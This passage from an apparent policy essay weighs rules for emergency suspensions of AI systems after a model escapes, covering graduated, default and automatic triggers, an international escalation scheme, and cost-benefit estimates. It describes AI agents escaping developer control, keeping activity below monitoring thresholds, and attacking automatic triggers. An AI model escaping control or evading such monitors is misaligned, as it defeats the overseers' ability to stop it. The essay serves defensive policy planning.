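*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses a method from safety engineering to describe how control actions fail. Operators may fail to act when they should, act when they should not, act too late, or keep a measure in place for the wrong length of time. Every rule for emergency suspensions reduces some of these errors but increases the risk of others.

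In a graduated suspension, officials start with the suspicious accounts and widen the suspension as evidence accumulates. This limits the harm from a false alarm, but a fast-moving model could spread faster than officials widen the suspension. The authority to act can be graduated too. According to *The Law of Stop*, the US environmental regulator normally goes to court to stop dangerous pollution, but can issue its own order for up to 60 days when a lawsuit is impracticable. Measurable thresholds would make each step easier to justify, as the ash limit did in 2010, but no comparable measurement exists for an escaped model.

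Another rule is to suspend by default unless someone can show within a set time that the alarm is false, as OpenAI now expects its responders to do within 30 minutes. This rule counters hesitation, which is common even when the danger is obvious. *The Law of Stop* reports that pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require it. In February 2026, people walked past a man trapped in an escalator near Boston for more than 20 minutes without pressing the stop button, and he later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes.

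The same article found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of 1,213 recorded AI incidents. This figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the records consist of harmful incidents and would mostly leave out needless stops. Suspending by default makes sense for a single account, but applying that rule to mass suspensions would let anyone who could fake a convincing alarm disrupt several countries.

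Automatic triggers are the fastest way to start a suspension. Gomez and colleagues cite stock markets, where regulators introduced circuit breakers after the 2010 "flash crash" briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value within 15 minutes. The breakers work because exchanges can see prices directly. A trigger for escaped models would have to rely on indirect signs such as large file transfers, and agents that knew the threshold could stay below it. Agents could also attack the trigger itself. In 2017, investigators found malware that could reprogram the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant, but only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. Automatic triggers are therefore better suited to slowing a server's connection than to switching off a region.

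A small authorised group of states could decide on any suspension affecting more than one account. Requiring two of three states to agree would avoid most false shutdowns without much delay if each had an official on duty. The group would still need warnings from outside, so any cloud company or government could ask it for a suspension. California's refinery rules work in a similar way, letting any employee recommend a shutdown and the qualified operator in charge order it. States outside the group might not accept its decisions, so they would have to agree in advance on its members and the limits of its power.

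### The triggers proposed in April 2026

Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. The possible results are escalation, which mobilises other governments, an alert, which offers information or support, and no action. After checking that AI contributed to the incident and that the incident is in scope, the assessor asks three questions:

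- Has an AI system given expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon?
- Have the weights of a model that could greatly increase the risk of misuse left the developer's control, without confirmed containment?
- Does the developer lack a confirmed ability to intervene in, correct or shut down the system or network of agents?

A single "yes" leads to immediate escalation, even if nobody has confirmed any harm. The proposal follows international health rules, which require countries to always report certain diseases, such as smallpox. Gomez and Machado explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that these cases leave little time to intervene.

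If all three answers are "no", the remaining criteria apply. They cover related incidents, the type and severity of harm, its spread across borders, and irreversible effects. Harm at either of the top two levels of a five-level scale leads to escalation. A serious near miss leads to an alert if the same failure could affect other developers or countries.

In the four-state scenario, the company in state A would answer "yes" to the second and third questions within the first hour. OpenAI's July incident is less clear. No weights escaped, but OpenAI arguably lacked confirmed control until it shut down the version of the model it had missed. It also could not have answered the questions before it knew about the escape. Gomez and colleagues argue for mandatory reporting because developers usually see the danger first but have the least incentive to report it.

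The researchers applied their criteria to ten real incidents, which resulted in escalation for five, an alert for two and no action for three. None involved stolen weights, so the exercise did little to test the trigger most relevant to the scenario.

Escalation means calling other governments, each of which would still decide for itself whether to order a shutdown or take other measures. A low threshold for escalation is reasonable because a needless call would do little harm, although Gomez and colleagues warn that escalating on weak evidence could cause unnecessary alarm and reduce confidence in the process. When the evidence is incomplete, they would initially assume the most irreversible harm consistent with the first reports and revise the estimate later. That is a sensible way to decide whom to warn, but using the same assumption to decide on a mass suspension would make almost every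 uncertain incident seem to justify one.

### Objections to the calculation

Officials would not know any of the four quantities with confidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines how AI could cause a catastrophe but deliberately gives no probability for one. It also points out that a shutdown works only if people can identify the danger in time, locate it and stop it without creating a greater one. The last two conditions correspond to e and C, which officials can easily overlook while arguing about p.

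Rough numbers are often enough to decide on a cheap step. In the first table, pausing the account would be worthwhile at 8% even if the harm were 1,000 times smaller. Similarly, *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* found that changing the assumed costs for New Zealand's Whakaari volcano altered how much money the forecasts saved, but the best alarm threshold stayed fairly stable. Researchers could check that threshold against past eruptions, but there are far too few AI escapes for a comparable check. For a mass suspension, reasonable estimates can lead to opposite answers. Two governments can still use the calculation to find out whether they disagree about the evidence, the likely harm or the cost.

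Extreme values of L are a more serious problem. If a life is worth $2.5 million, the deaths of all eight billion people would be a loss of $20 quadrillion. If one real escape in a million led to human extinction, that possibility alone would add $20 billion to the average harm, tripling it. If one in 10,000 did, it would add $2 trillion, and the mass suspension would be worth its extra cost at a probability of only about 0.5%. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish between these two rates.

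A tiny probability of extinction that nobody can check should not settle the decision, though officials should not ignore it. They could calculate the result with and without extinction. If a mass suspension were justified only when extinction was included, they could require specific evidence that this model could cause it. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step from an initial failure to extinction needs its own evidence. Officials should apply the same standard to C, since there is also a tiny probability that a sudden loss of communications would lead a nuclear power to believe it was under attack.

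Suspending services can also kill people, such as hospital patients. At $2.5 million per life, 100 deaths would add only $250 million to the $2 billion cost of the mass suspension, so the calculation would barely change. But many people would see a moral difference between deaths that a government causes and deaths that it fails to prevent. The value placed on a life is also a political choice. The Auckland study's lower value, NZ$1.8 million, raises the probability needed for an evacuation by a factor of about 2.5. Ministers should therefore see separate figures for the deaths expected with and without a suspension, as well as the total in dollars.

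Exempting hospitals would save lives but let agents that had hijacked a hospital's account keep running. Preparation is a better solution. Marzocchi and Woo (2009) propose using cost-benefit analysis both to plan early preparations for a volcanic crisis and to decide on evacuation. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) recommends that operators avoid any dependency that would prevent an emergency shutdown. If they find one, they should restore their ability to shut the system down before it continues safety-relevant work. A hospital that had practised running without its AI systems for 12 hours would be much safer during a short suspension, and officials would have less reason to delay one.
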